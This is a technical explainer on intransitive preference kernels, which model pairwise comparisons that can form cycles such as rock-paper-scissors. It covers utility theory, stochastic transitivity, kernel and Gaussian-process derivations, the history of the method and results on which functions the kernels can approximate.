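# Intransitive preference kernels: learning pairwise preferences that need not fit a utility function

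## What must preferences satisfy for a utility function to exist?

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so no ranking of the three moves agrees with all three results. An intransitive preference kernel is a machine-learning tool for predicting comparisons that may form a cycle like this. It measures how similar two pairs of items are. A model that uses it can learn from past comparisons to predict which of two items will win, without assuming that every item has a fixed score.

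*From ranking to intransitive preference learning* (Pahikkala, Waegeman and colleagues) introduced the kernel with the example of a betting company setting odds on tennis matches, where player A may tend to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. *Learning intransitive reciprocal relations with kernel methods* (Pahikkala, Waegeman and colleagues, 2010) is a journal version. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) used the kernel in Gaussian processes, a family of probabilistic models for learning unknown functions. The items being compared may be players, meals, web pages or laptops. The model receives each item as a feature vector x, a list of numbers such as a laptop's speed, storage and weight.

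Most methods for learning preferences start from the opposite assumption, that there is a utility function: a function u that gives each item one number, so that a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). Economists have worked out precisely what this assumption demands. Write x ≻ y for "the person prefers x to y". Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, call a preference consistent when it has two properties:

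- Asymmetry: if x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x.
- Negative transitivity: if x ≻ y, then for every third item z, x ≻ z or z ≻ y (or both).

Asymmetry is easy to accept. Negative transitivity is less familiar and stronger than it looks. If x ≻ y, every other item must be strictly below x or strictly above y, as a third mark on a ruler would be. Together the two properties imply ordinary transitivity. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. By negative transitivity, x ≻ y gives either x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Since y ≻ z, asymmetry rules out z ≻ y, so x ≻ z.

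On a finite set of items, a utility function exists if and only if the preference has both properties, a result that Benavoli and Azzimonti take from a textbook by the economist David Kreps. A preference given by a utility function has both properties because the ordering of numbers does. For the other direction, let u(x) be the number of items that x beats. If x ≻ y, then by transitivity x beats y and everything that y beats, so u(x) > u(y). Conversely, if u(x) > u(y), then x beats some item z that y does not beat. By negative transitivity, x ≻ z implies that x ≻ y or y ≻ z, and since y ≻ z is false, x ≻ y. Only the order of the values matters, so any strictly increasing function of u represents the same preference.

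Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proved the same equivalence for countable sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but showed that it can fail for larger ones. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order on the plane, which compares points by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. This order has both properties but no utility function. If a utility function u existed, each first coordinate a would have its own interval, from u(a,0) to u(a,1), and no two of these intervals could overlap. Each would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of a and only countably many fractions. Fishburn restores the equivalence by also requiring a countable collection of items such that one of them lies between any two items outside it that differ in rank.

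A condition that is easier to check, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in the 1950s, is that the items fill a connected region of space and the preference is continuous, so that small changes in an item cannot make it jump in the order. It is not enough for the items to be vectors of real numbers, because the lexicographic order is defined on such vectors and has no utility function. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) is written as if it were enough. This matters little for data, because any dataset contains finitely many items.

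### Cycles and incomparable items

An asymmetric preference can fail negative transitivity in two ways. The more obvious is a cycle, where A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Since A ≻ B, negative transitivity requires that A ≻ C or C ≻ B, but asymmetry rules out the first because C ≻ A and the second because B ≻ C.

The other involves no circle. Suppose each item is scored on two criteria, and one item beats another only if it scores higher on both, a strict form of what economists call Pareto dominance. For example, let x = (3,1), y = (2,0) and z = (0,3). Then x beats y, but x and y are each better than z on the first criterion and worse on the second, so z is comparable with neither. Negative transitivity requires z to lose to x or beat y, and it does neither. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a buyer who cares about both the speed and the weight of a laptop. They add that items can also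 be incomparable because the buyer doesn't know enough, for instance whether the machine will run simulations or only office software.

Fishburn gives an example with a single criterion, in which someone thinks $1,000 is about the right sum for a project and likes other sums less the further they are from it. This person prefers $955 to $950, yet may have no sure preference between $1,080 and either of them, because it is harder to compare sums on opposite sides of the ideal than two sums on the same side.

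Incomparability is a less serious obstacle to a utility function than a cycle. Fishburn shows that if a preference on a countable set is transitive and no item is preferred to itself, some function u still satisfies one direction of the definition, namely that u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y. In the Pareto example, the sum of the scores is such a function, with 4 for x, 3 for z and 2 for y. The converse fails because u(x) > u(z) although the person does not prefer x to z. A cycle rules out even the first direction, since it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is a contradiction.

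If the person decides every pair of distinct items, a utility function exists exactly when there are no cycles of three. To see why, suppose x ≻ y and some z neither loses to x nor beats y. Then z must beat x and lose to y, which gives the cycle x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x. Chau and colleagues work in this setting, where every comparison has a winner. Having to choose between incomparable items may create a cycle that was not there before. In the Pareto example, picking z over x and y over z is enough.

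### From preferences to probabilities

The same two players can get different results when they play again, and people can change their answers, so most models predict the probability Q(x,y) that x beats y. If there are no draws, Q(x,y) + Q(y,x) = 1. Pahikkala and colleagues call a Q with this property a reciprocal relation, and the property is the probabilistic counterpart of asymmetry.

Transitivity has several counterparts for probabilistic preferences. *A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* (Waegeman, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2011) fits the three best known into one scheme. When Q(x,y) and Q(y,z) are both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires Q(x,z) to be at least 1/2, moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of the two probabilities, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. If A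 beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 50% of the time under the weak condition, 70% under the moderate and 80% under the strong.

Whether a ranking exists depends on the weak condition. Say that x is at least as good as y when Q(x,y) ≥ 1/2. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that weak stochastic transitivity is then the transitivity of this relation, which is equivalent to negative transitivity of the strict preference Q(x,y) > 1/2. The representation theorem therefore applies as before. Pahikkala and colleagues credit the mathematical psychologists Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes with the result that a function f with Q(x,y) ≤ 1/2 exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) exists if and only if Q is weakly stochastically transitive. They state it without restricting the set, but infinite sets need the same care as in the original theorem. For example, a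 Q that always picks the lexicographically higher point is weakly transitive but has no such f.

Utility models in machine learning assume more than a ranking. They usually make the probability that x beats y depend on the difference u(x) − u(y). This implies strong stochastic transitivity, because if x is preferred to y and y to z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps and so is at least as large as either. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common of these models, the odds multiply. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, which gives A odds of 28 to 3 against C, or about 90%. If A actually beats C only 55% of the time, the ranking A, B, C is still correct for every pair, but no model based on utility differences can reproduce all three probabilities. A utility model can therefore fit badly on data with no cycles, so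 when a more flexible model predicts better, cycles are only one possible explanation.

Strong transitivity requires a better item to do at least as well as a worse one against any third opponent. One reason to keep this condition is that, according to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), no method can guarantee convergence to the true probabilities in the worst case under the weak or moderate condition alone. That result applies to win rates without any information about the items' features. A method that drops strong transitivity needs another assumption, and kernel methods assume that pairs of items with similar features have similar outcomes.

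A convenient way to build a reciprocal relation is to start with a preference function q(x,y), whose sign gives the winner and whose size gives the strength of the preference. A link function then converts q into a probability. Chau and colleagues use the logistic link, Q(x,y) = 1/(1 + e^(−q(x,y))), which turns q = 0 into 50%, q = 1 into 73% and q = 2 into 88%. Benavoli and colleagues use the probit link, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For both links, the values at t and −t add to 1, so Q is reciprocal exactly when q is skew-symmetric, meaning that q(x,y) = −q(y,x).

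The usual utility model is the special case q(x,y) = u(x) − u(y). The utilities then cancel around any loop of three items, so q(x,y) + q(y,z) + q(z,x) = 0. In rock-paper-scissors, with q = 1 for each of the three wins, the sum is 3, so no such u exists. Conversely, if every loop of three sums to zero, we can pick any item r and define u(x) = q(x,r), which gives q(x,y) = u(x) − u(y). These utilities represent more than an order, because the link gives meaning to the size of each difference. The only change to them that leaves the predictions the same is adding a constant to every utility.

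A cycle in a handful of answers is weak evidence of a cycle in Q, because the outcomes are random and can form cycles even when a utility function fits the preferences perfectly. For example, if each pair among three equally good items is compared once, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

### Kernels and Gaussian processes

Learning preferences now amounts to learning the function q from examples, and kernels are a standard means of learning functions. A kernel k(x,x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. What separates it from an arbitrary similarity score is that it must equal an inner product: there has to be a feature map φ that turns each input into a vector, possibly an infinitely long one, such that k(x,x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. For single numbers, k(x,x′) = (1 + xx′)² is a kernel, with feature map φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²), as multiplying out confirms. The practical gain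 is that one can compute k without ever writing φ down. Benavoli and Azzimonti give as a typical choice the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x,x′) = s² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / 2ℓᵢ²),

which equals s² for identical items and falls towards zero as they move apart. The lengthscale ℓᵢ controls how much a difference in feature i counts.

Each kernel can learn a particular set of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains all weighted sums f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ k(x,xᵢ), for any items xᵢ and weights βᵢ, together with their limits. For the kernel (1 + xx′)² these are the quadratic functions. The RKHS also has a norm, which measures complexity and for such a sum is given by ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ βⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ). To fit a function to N examples, one minimises the average error on the examples plus λ‖f‖², where a larger λ favours simpler functions. By the representer theorem, the minimiser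 is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the N training inputs, so one only has to find N weights instead of searching an infinite set of functions.

The function q takes a pair of items as input, so the kernel used to learn it, K((x,y),(x′,y′)), compares one pair with another. If swapping x and y flips the sign of K, it also flips the sign of every weighted sum of such kernels, so every q in the RKHS is skew-symmetric without further constraint. K also determines whether these functions can represent cyclic preferences.

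A Gaussian process (GP) approaches the same task by placing a probability distribution over functions. The function values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, usually with mean zero and covariances given by a kernel. Suppose that k(x,x) = k(x′,x′) = 1 and k(x,x′) = 0.9. Before any data, the values at x and x′ each have mean 0 and variance 1. A noise-free observation of 2 at x raises the mean at x′ to 1.8 and lowers the variance there to 0.19. If k(x,x′) were 0.1, the same observation would raise the mean only to 0.2 and lower the variance only to 0.99. With many noisy observations, the updated mean is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs, as in the representer theorem, and the GP also provides a measure of uncertainty. Wins and losses make the calculation harder because they depend on q only through the link function.

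For preferences, we can place the Gaussian process on u or directly on q. A process on u implies one on q, because differences of jointly Gaussian values are Gaussian. Every q drawn from that process passes the loop test. A process directly on q takes pairs as inputs, and its covariance K determines how much a result between x and y changes the prediction for x′ against y′.

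## How is an intransitive preference kernel built?

To compare pairs of items, a kernel needs features that describe a pair. Let Ψ(x,y) be any feature map on ordered pairs, so that it turns "x against y" into a vector. A weight vector w then gives the function ⟨w, Ψ(x,y)⟩. Nothing ties Ψ(x,y) to Ψ(y,x), so this function may be positive in both orders, which would mean that each item beats the other. Pahikkala and colleagues prevent this with a subtraction. They replace Ψ with

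Φ(x,y) = Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(y,x).

Swapping the items gives Φ(y,x) = Ψ(y,x) − Ψ(x,y) = −Φ(x,y). The function q(x,y) = ⟨w, Φ(x,y)⟩ is therefore skew-symmetric for any weights w. This means q(x,x) = 0, so an item has a 50% chance against itself.

After the subtraction, Φ can still represent every skew-symmetric function that Ψ could. If ⟨w, Ψ(x,y)⟩ changes sign when x and y are swapped, it equals half the difference between its values at (x,y) and (y,x), which is ½⟨w, Φ(x,y)⟩.

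The kernel is the inner product of two of these difference vectors. Write K_Ψ for the inner product of the original features. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

K((x,y),(x′,y′)) = ⟨Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(y,x), Ψ(x′,y′) − Ψ(y′,x′)⟩

= K_Ψ((x,y),(x′,y′)) + K_Ψ((y,x),(y′,x′)) − K_Ψ((x,y),(y′,x′)) − K_Ψ((y,x),(x′,y′)).

The terms with a plus sign compare the two pairs in the same order, and the terms with a minus sign compare them in opposite orders. K can be negative, in which case a win for x over y is evidence that x′ will lose to y′.

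Chau and colleagues describe a cruder baseline for getting predictions that agree in both orders. It trains an ordinary classifier on every comparison twice, once as (x,y) and once as (y,x) with the opposite label, and then averages the classifier's two predictions for each new pair. This works with any classifier, but it doubles the data, and they call its theoretical justification questionable. With Φ, the second copy would be redundant because ⟨w, Φ(y,x)⟩ = −⟨w, Φ(x,y)⟩, so a function that fits "x beats y" fits "y loses to x" equally well.

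The choice of Ψ settles whether the model can represent cycles.

### When Ψ ignores the second item

Let φ be the feature map of the base kernel, so that k(x,x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, and set Ψ(x,y) = φ(x). Then Φ(x,y) = φ(x) − φ(y), and the model is

q(x,y) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ − ⟨w, φ(y)⟩ = u(x) − u(y), with u(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩.

This is the utility model. Here K_Ψ looks only at the first item of each pair, so the four terms reduce to

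K_T((x,y),(x′,y′)) = k(x,x′) + k(y,y′) − k(x,y′) − k(y,x′),

the transitive preference kernel. By the representer theorem, fitting it to comparisons (xᵢ,yᵢ) gives a utility of the form u(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ (k(xᵢ,x) − k(yᵢ,x)). A comparison with a positive weight aᵢ raises the utility of items that resemble xᵢ and lowers the utility of items that resemble yᵢ.

Listing the second item's features in Ψ alongside the first item's does not let the model represent intransitive preferences. If Ψ(x,y) lists φ(x) and then φ(y), then Φ(x,y) lists φ(x) − φ(y) and then φ(y) − φ(x), and the kernel is exactly 2K_T. To represent preferences that don't fit a utility function, the model needs features that combine the two items.

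Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, reached K_T by another route. They started from a model that Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani had proposed in 2005, which places a Gaussian process with covariance k on the utility u. Since covariance is linear in each of its arguments,

Cov(u(x) − u(y), u(x′) − u(y′)) = k(x,x′) − k(x,y′) − k(y,x′) + k(y,y′).

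A Gaussian process on u with covariance k is thus equivalent to a Gaussian process on q with covariance K_T. Houlsby and colleagues wanted this result so that they could learn preferences with their active learning method, in which the algorithm chooses which question to ask next. The method was designed for classifiers that sort single inputs into two classes. Once q has its own kernel, learning preferences becomes classifying pairs, so the method applies directly.

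Adding a constant c to the base kernel does not change K_T, because c is added twice and subtracted twice. This corresponds to adding a constant to every utility, which leaves the preferences unchanged.

### When Ψ multiplies the features of the two items

For the intransitive kernel, Pahikkala and colleagues take Ψ(x,y) = φ(x) ⊗ φ(y). The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which here is the list of all products φᵢ(x)φⱼ(y) of one feature of x and one feature of y. The inner product of two such lists factorises:

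Σᵢ Σⱼ φᵢ(x)φⱼ(y)φᵢ(x′)φⱼ(y′) = (Σᵢ φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′)) (Σⱼ φⱼ(y)φⱼ(y′)) = k(x,x′) k(y,y′).

In the four-term formula, both positive terms are now k(x,x′)k(y,y′) and both negative terms are k(x,y′)k(y,x′), so the kernel is 2[k(x,x′)k(y,y′) − k(x,y′)k(y,x′)]. Dividing Φ by √2 removes the factor of 2 and leaves the intransitive preference kernel:

K_I((x,y),(x′,y′)) = k(x,x′) k(y,y′) − k(x,y′) k(y,x′).

Up to scale, the preference kernel's features for a pair (x, y) are the differences φᵢ(x)φⱼ(y) − φⱼ(x)φᵢ(y). These are zero when i = j, and swapping i and j only changes the sign, so d features per item give d(d−1)/2 distinct features per pair, or 4,950 when d = 100. The kernel can be computed from only four values of k, without computing these features, even when φ is infinitely long, as it is for the squared exponential.

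A weighted sum of these features has the form

q(x,y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φᵢ(x) φⱼ(y), with Wᵢⱼ = −Wⱼᵢ.

For a fixed opponent y, this is a linear score for x whose weights depend on y. In the utility model, x has the same score u(x) against every opponent, and only the threshold u(y) changes. Here, different features can count against different opponents, so x can do well against y and badly against z for reasons unrelated to overall strength.

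Rock-paper-scissors fits this form exactly. In one of their experiments, Pahikkala and colleagues describe each player by the probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors, and use the ordinary inner product of these vectors as the base kernel. Write x = (r₁, p₁, s₁) and y = (r₂, p₂, s₂). The three distinct features of the pair are

r₁s₂ − s₁r₂, s₁p₂ − p₁s₂ and p₁r₂ − r₁p₂.

The first feature is the probability that x wins with rock against scissors, minus the probability that x loses with scissors against rock. The other two do the same for scissors against paper and for paper against rock. If each has weight 1, their sum is the probability that x wins minus the probability that x loses. Pahikkala and colleagues give an example in which x plays rock or paper with equal probability and y plays paper or scissors with equal probability. The features are then 1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. Their sum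 is −1/4, which matches the fact that x wins a quarter of the rounds and loses half. A utility model with the same inputs could only learn a rule such as "more rock is better", which is wrong against anyone who plays paper.

The formula for K_I is also a determinant, that of the 2-by-2 matrix of base-kernel values with rows

(k(x,x′), k(x,y′)) and (k(y,x′), k(y,y′)).

The kernel's symmetries follow from its form as a determinant. Swapping x and y swaps the rows, and swapping x′ and y′ swaps the columns. Either swap flips the determinant's sign. If x = y, the rows are equal and the determinant is zero. K_T uses the same four numbers, but adds the two on the diagonal and subtracts the other two.

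K_T adds similarities and K_I multiplies them, so they differ in how much one result affects predictions for other matches. Suppose that A beats B and then plays C. Let k be 1 for identical items, b for B and C, and 0 between A and either of them. Under K_T, the covariance of q(A,B) and q(A,C) is 1 + b and each has variance 2, so their correlation is (1 + b)/2. Under K_I, the covariance is b and each variance is 1, so the correlation is b. When B and C are very similar, with b = 0.9, the correlations are close, at 0.95 under K_T and 0.9 under K_I. When B and C have nothing in common (b = 0), the correlation is 0.5 under K_T and 0 under K_I. A win over any opponent is therefore evidence of general strength in a utility model, but with the intransitive kernel and this k, a win over B is evidence only about opponents who resemble B. This is a disadvantage if the items do have a general strength,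 because the model then needs separate comparisons to learn what a utility model infers from one.

A small change to the base kernel reduces this cost. Adding a constant c > 0 to k amounts to giving every item one more feature, with the value √c. Multiplying out the new determinant shows that K_I turns into

K_I + c K_T.

Adding two kernels corresponds to adding functions, so q is now the sum of a part that can be cyclic and a difference of utilities, and c sets the prior weight of the utility part. With c = 1, the correlation between q(A,B) and q(A,C) for unrelated B and C rises from 0 to 1/3.

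The extra feature also fixes a problem with the linear base kernel k(x,x′) = ⟨x,x′⟩. If x is a multiple of y, say x = 2y, then xᵢyⱼ − xⱼyᵢ = 0 for all i and j. The model therefore has to predict a tie between two laptops if one has exactly twice the speed, storage and weight of the other, no matter how many buyers prefer the same one. Items with a single feature would all tie. Adding a constant feature gives the vectors (1, y) and (1, 2y), which are not multiples of each other. The squared-exponential kernel does not have this problem, because no two distinct items have parallel feature vectors under it.

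Waegeman and colleagues also derive a kernel for symmetric relations, in which order does not matter, by changing the minus sign in Φ to a plus. This gives 2[k(x,x′)k(y,y′) + k(x,y′)k(y,x′)], which bioinformatics researchers have used to predict which proteins interact. Without the factor of 2, the plus and minus versions average to k(x,x′)k(y,y′), the kernel of the Kronecker product itself, so K_I is the skew-symmetric part of that kernel, up to a constant factor. Waegeman and colleagues recommend the full Kronecker product kernel when a relation is neither symmetric nor skew-symmetric, as with trust, where A may trust B whether or not B trusts A.

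### Checking the kernels on covariance matrices

If one row of a Gaussian process's covariance matrix is a fixed combination of other rows, then in every function the process can produce, the value of q for that row is the same combination of the values for those other rows. The rank of the matrix is the number of values that can vary independently. Benavoli and Azzimonti use this to test which properties of a preference a kernel enforces.

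For the pairs (x,y) and (y,x), flipping one pair flips the sign of the kernel, so both kernels give a matrix of the form

v × [1, −1; −1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The variance v is k(x,x) + k(y,y) − 2k(x,y) for K_T and k(x,x)k(y,y) − k(x,y)² for K_I. Each row is minus the other, so the rank is one whenever v is positive. The correlation is −1, and q(y,x) = −q(x,y) in every draw.

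Transitivity involves three pairs: (x,y), (y,z) and (x,z). Because utilities cancel around a loop, a utility model has q(x,z) = q(x,y) + q(y,z), so under K_T the third row of the covariance matrix must be the sum of the first two, and the rank is at most 2. To see this in numbers, let k be 1 for identical items and 0 for different ones, so that the utilities of x, y and z are independent with variance 1. The matrix for K_T is then:

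| | q(x,y) | q(y,z) | q(x,z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q(x,y) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| q(y,z) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| q(x,z) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The −1 arises because y is the second item in (x,y) and the first in (y,z), so a high utility for y lowers q(x,y) and raises q(y,z). Adding the first two rows gives the third, (1, 1, 2), so if q(x,y) = 0.5 and q(y,z) = 1, then q(x,z) must be 1.5, with no uncertainty. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the same argument for a general k, but the last entry of their matrix is misprinted and should be k(x,x) + k(z,z) − 2k(x,z). With only one k(x,z) subtracted, the first two rows would not sum to the third.

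With the same k, each variance under K_I is 1·1 − 0·0 = 1. The covariance of q(x,y) and q(y,z) is k(x,y)k(y,z) − k(x,z)k(y,y) = 0·0 − 0·1 = 0, and the other two covariances are also zero. The covariance matrix is therefore the 3×3 identity, which has rank 3. Knowing q(x,y) and q(y,z) now gives no information about q(x,z), which still has mean 0 and variance 1 and may well be negative and complete a cycle.

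For a general base kernel, let G be the 3-by-3 matrix of values of k among x, y and z. The entries of the K_I matrix are the determinants of the 2-by-2 submatrices of G, so by a classical identity the K_I matrix has determinant (det G)². It therefore has rank 3 exactly when G is invertible, that is, when φ(x), φ(y) and φ(z) are linearly independent. Under the squared-exponential kernel, this holds for any three distinct items.

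A rank of 3 is not necessary for cycles, however. Take items with two features each and the linear base kernel, and place x, y and z at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Then k is 1 for identical items and −1/2 for different ones, and the K_I matrix is

3/4 × [1, 1, −1; 1, 1, −1; −1, −1, 1].

Its rank is one, lower than for the utility model, yet it forces q(x,y) = q(y,z) = −q(x,z). Every function this process produces is therefore a cycle in one direction or the other, unless all three values are zero. The test for a utility model is thus whether the third row is the sum of the first two. A low rank means that the values of q depend on each other, but not necessarily in the way a utility function requires.

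### Where the kernels came from

The transitive kernel is about ten years older than the intransitive one. In 1999 Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, studied how to sort items into ordered grades, such as relevant, partially relevant and irrelevant documents. They recast the task as classifying pairs of items and used the difference between two items' feature vectors as the features of the pair. They observed that the inner product of two such differences expands into four inner products, each of which a kernel can replace. Pahikkala et al. and Waegeman et al. credit the kernel to a 2000 book chapter by the same three authors.

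Herbrich and colleagues already knew that the best possible predictions for each pair can form a cycle, even though every item has a grade. Suppose that different readers grade the same document differently, so that A is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, B to get 1, 6 or 8, and C to get 3, 5 or 7. A gets a higher grade than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. Predicting a cycle is therefore right most often. Herbrich and colleagues still kept the utility function, and pointed out that requiring transitivity leaves the algorithm fewer functions to choose from. This is sensible for documents, because a search engine has to list its results in some order anyway.

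In *Regularized Least-Squares for Learning Non-Transitive Preferences between Strategies* (Pahikkala, Tsivtsivadze and colleagues, 2008), a paper for the Finnish Artificial Intelligence Conference, Pahikkala's group in Turku asked whether non-transitive preferences need to be learned and whether a computer can learn them efficiently, using rock-paper-scissors as the example. Willem Waegeman and Bernard De Baets of Ghent University then joined the project, and the workshop paper of September 2009 set out the construction with Ψ and Φ and named the result the "intransitive kernel". Pahikkala and colleagues published the journal version in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2010. All of this work used regularised least squares, which fits a single function q by minimising squared errors plus the penalty λ‖q‖².

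In a paper at a 2022 conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, Chau and colleagues used K_I in a Gaussian process. They say that the kernel is not new, but that to their knowledge nobody had used it this way before. Like K_T, K_I is a kernel on pairs, so it can replace K_T in a model like that of Houlsby and colleagues without any other change.

Each group has its own names for the two kernels:

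| Source | Transitive preference kernel | Intransitive preference kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Pahikkala and colleagues | transitive kernel | intransitive kernel |
| Houlsby and colleagues | preference judgement kernel | not used |
| Waegeman and colleagues | no name | reciprocal Kronecker product pairwise kernel |
| Chau and colleagues | preference kernel | generalised preferential kernel |
| Benavoli and Azzimonti | preference induced kernel | nontransitive or intransitive preference kernel |

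The formulas also differ by a constant: Pahikkala et al. and Waegeman et al. keep the factor of 2 in the intransitive kernel, while Chau et al. and Benavoli and Azzimonti leave it out. (One equation in the workshop paper has a further 2 in front of the second product only, which must be a misprint because the function would no longer be skew-symmetric.) The factor does not change which functions the kernel can represent. In regularised least squares, doubling the kernel halves the norm ‖q‖², which has the same effect as halving λ, so the factor makes no practical difference when λ is tuned on data.

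In a Gaussian process, the factor of 2 doubles the prior variance of q. An adjustable scale s² in the base kernel can compensate for this, but the base kernel formula that Chau and colleagues give has only an adjustable lengthscale. This kernel always equals 1 for identical items, so without the factor of 2, the variance of q(x,y) is 1 − k(x,y)² and the standard deviation cannot exceed 1. With the logistic link, a value of q one standard deviation above zero then gives a win probability of at most 73%. The factor of 2 raises this limit to 80%, so the same data could lead to somewhat more confident predictions.

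## Which preferences can the kernel represent, and how likely does it make cycles?

On a finite set of items, K_I can usually reproduce any pattern of preferences, cyclic or not. Take n items x₁, …, xₙ and a skew-symmetric table T, where T_ab is the value that q should have for item a against item b. Let G be the matrix of base-kernel values among the items. If G is invertible, put A = G⁻¹TG⁻¹ and define

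q(x,y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ k(x,xᵢ) k(y,xⱼ).

For items a and b, this is entry (a,b) of the matrix GAG, which equals T_ab. A is skew-symmetric because T is, so pairing the terms for (i,j) and (j,i) turns q into a weighted sum of values of K_I, and q belongs to the RKHS of K_I. With the squared-exponential kernel, G is invertible for any set of distinct items. Fifty laptops form 1,225 pairs, and the model can give each pair any value independently of the others. A utility model has only 49 free numbers, because adding the same constant to all fifty utilities doesn't change the preferences.

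Pahikkala and colleagues express this in terms of training error. With a suitable base kernel, some function in the RKHS fits the training comparisons as well as any skew-symmetric function. The lowest possible error may be above zero, because the same pair can produce different results. If A wins seven of ten matches against B, and we code a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the best prediction under squared error is 0.4.

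### From finite tables to continuous functions

When the items fill a region of space, a finite table can no longer describe q, but the RKHS may still be able to approximate every continuous q. A kernel is universal if, for every continuous function f and every ε > 0, its RKHS contains a function that stays within ε of f everywhere. Waegeman and colleagues proved that if the base kernel is universal on a compact metric space, such as a closed and bounded region of ℝᵈ, then the RKHS of K_I can approximate every continuous skew-symmetric function on pairs to within any ε > 0.

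They also proved that the product kernel k(x,x′)k(y,y′) is universal for all continuous functions of pairs, and the result for K_I follows. Suppose a function g in the product kernel's RKHS is within ε of a skew-symmetric target t on every pair. Then ½(g(x,y) − g(y,x)) is also within ε of t, because t equals its own skew-symmetric part, and this function belongs to the RKHS of K_I.

The compactness assumption excludes ℝᵈ and infinite discrete sets. Chau and colleagues extended the theorem to locally compact Hausdorff spaces, which include both. If the base kernel is c₀-universal, meaning it can approximate every continuous function that vanishes at infinity, then K_I can approximate every continuous skew-symmetric q that vanishes at infinity. For such a q, q(x,y) approaches 0 when either item moves far away.

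Because of this last condition, the theorem is narrower than the introduction by Chau and colleagues suggests, which describes the result as covering any bounded continuous skew-symmetric function. On ℝᵈ, the theorem excludes every utility model u(x) − u(y) except the trivial one, where u is constant. If u(x) − u(y) goes to 0 for each fixed y as x goes to infinity, then u(x) approaches u(y) for every y, so all the values u(y) must be equal. For example, tanh(x) − tanh(y) is bounded and continuous, but no function in the RKHS of K_I with a squared-exponential base is close to it everywhere. The restriction doesn't matter on a bounded region, because we can fade the target to zero outside the region without changing it inside.

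The difference affects predictions for unusual items. Under K_I with a squared-exponential base, an item far from all the training data has about a 50% chance against every opponent, even one that has lost to every other item. Under K_T with the same base kernel, the unusual item's utility goes to its prior mean of 0, but the model still estimates a low utility for that opponent, so it predicts that the unusual item will win.

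Neither theorem guarantees good predictions from a finite dataset. Waegeman and colleagues note that their theorem for the product kernel guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that a training set is likely to represent it. Suppose we know q exactly for 1,224 of the 1,225 pairs of laptops. For any value we pick for the last pair, the RKHS contains a function that takes that value and fits all the known ones. In a utility model, the known values would determine the last one. With K_I, the prediction for the last pair depends on the penalty λ‖q‖² or, in a Gaussian process, on the prior.

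An approximation within ε is also guaranteed to get the winner right only where the absolute value of the true q exceeds ε, so it can misjudge near-ties. The theorems concern continuous functions, so they do not directly cover a relation that jumps from certain victory to certain defeat.

### The base kernel decides whether cycles are possible

With a simple base kernel, K_I may not allow any cycles. Suppose each item is a single number and k(x,x′) = 1 + xx′. Multiplying out gives

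K_I = (1 + xx′)(1 + yy′) − (1 + xy′)(1 + yx′) = (x − y)(x′ − y′).

Every q in the RKHS therefore has the form w(x − y) for some number w. Either larger items always win or smaller ones do, so the intransitive kernel gives a utility model here.

This base kernel has two features per item, φ(x) = (1, x). With any two features, q(x,y) is a constant times φ₁(x)φ₂(y) − φ₂(x)φ₁(y), which equals the product of the lengths of φ(x) and φ(y) times the sine of the angle from φ(x) to φ(y). If the constant is positive, x beats y when φ(y) lies less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from φ(x). Three vectors 120 degrees apart therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because each beats the next one counterclockwise. The vectors (1, x) cannot form a cycle because they all point to the right, within 180 degrees of each other, so their angles put them in order.

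Squaring the base kernel is enough to change this. The features of (1 + xx′)² are 1, √2·x and x², and the functions in the RKHS of K_I now have the form

q(x,y) = (x − y)(α + β(x + y) + γxy).

With α = −1, β = 0 and γ = −2, the items −1, 0 and 1 form a cycle, because q(−1,0) = 1, q(0,1) = 1 and q(1,−1) = 2. Items with one feature can therefore have cyclic preferences, provided that the base kernel has more than two features of its own.

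### Cyclic preferences between lotteries

With the linear base kernel, the functions in the RKHS are q(x,y) = xᵀAy, where A is a skew-symmetric matrix. In economics, Fishburn introduced this form in 1982 as skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a generalisation of expected utility for choice under risk. The items are lotteries, and x lists the probability of each prize. Entry A_ab is the strength of the preference for prize a over prize b, and xᵀAy is the average strength when one prize is drawn independently from each lottery.

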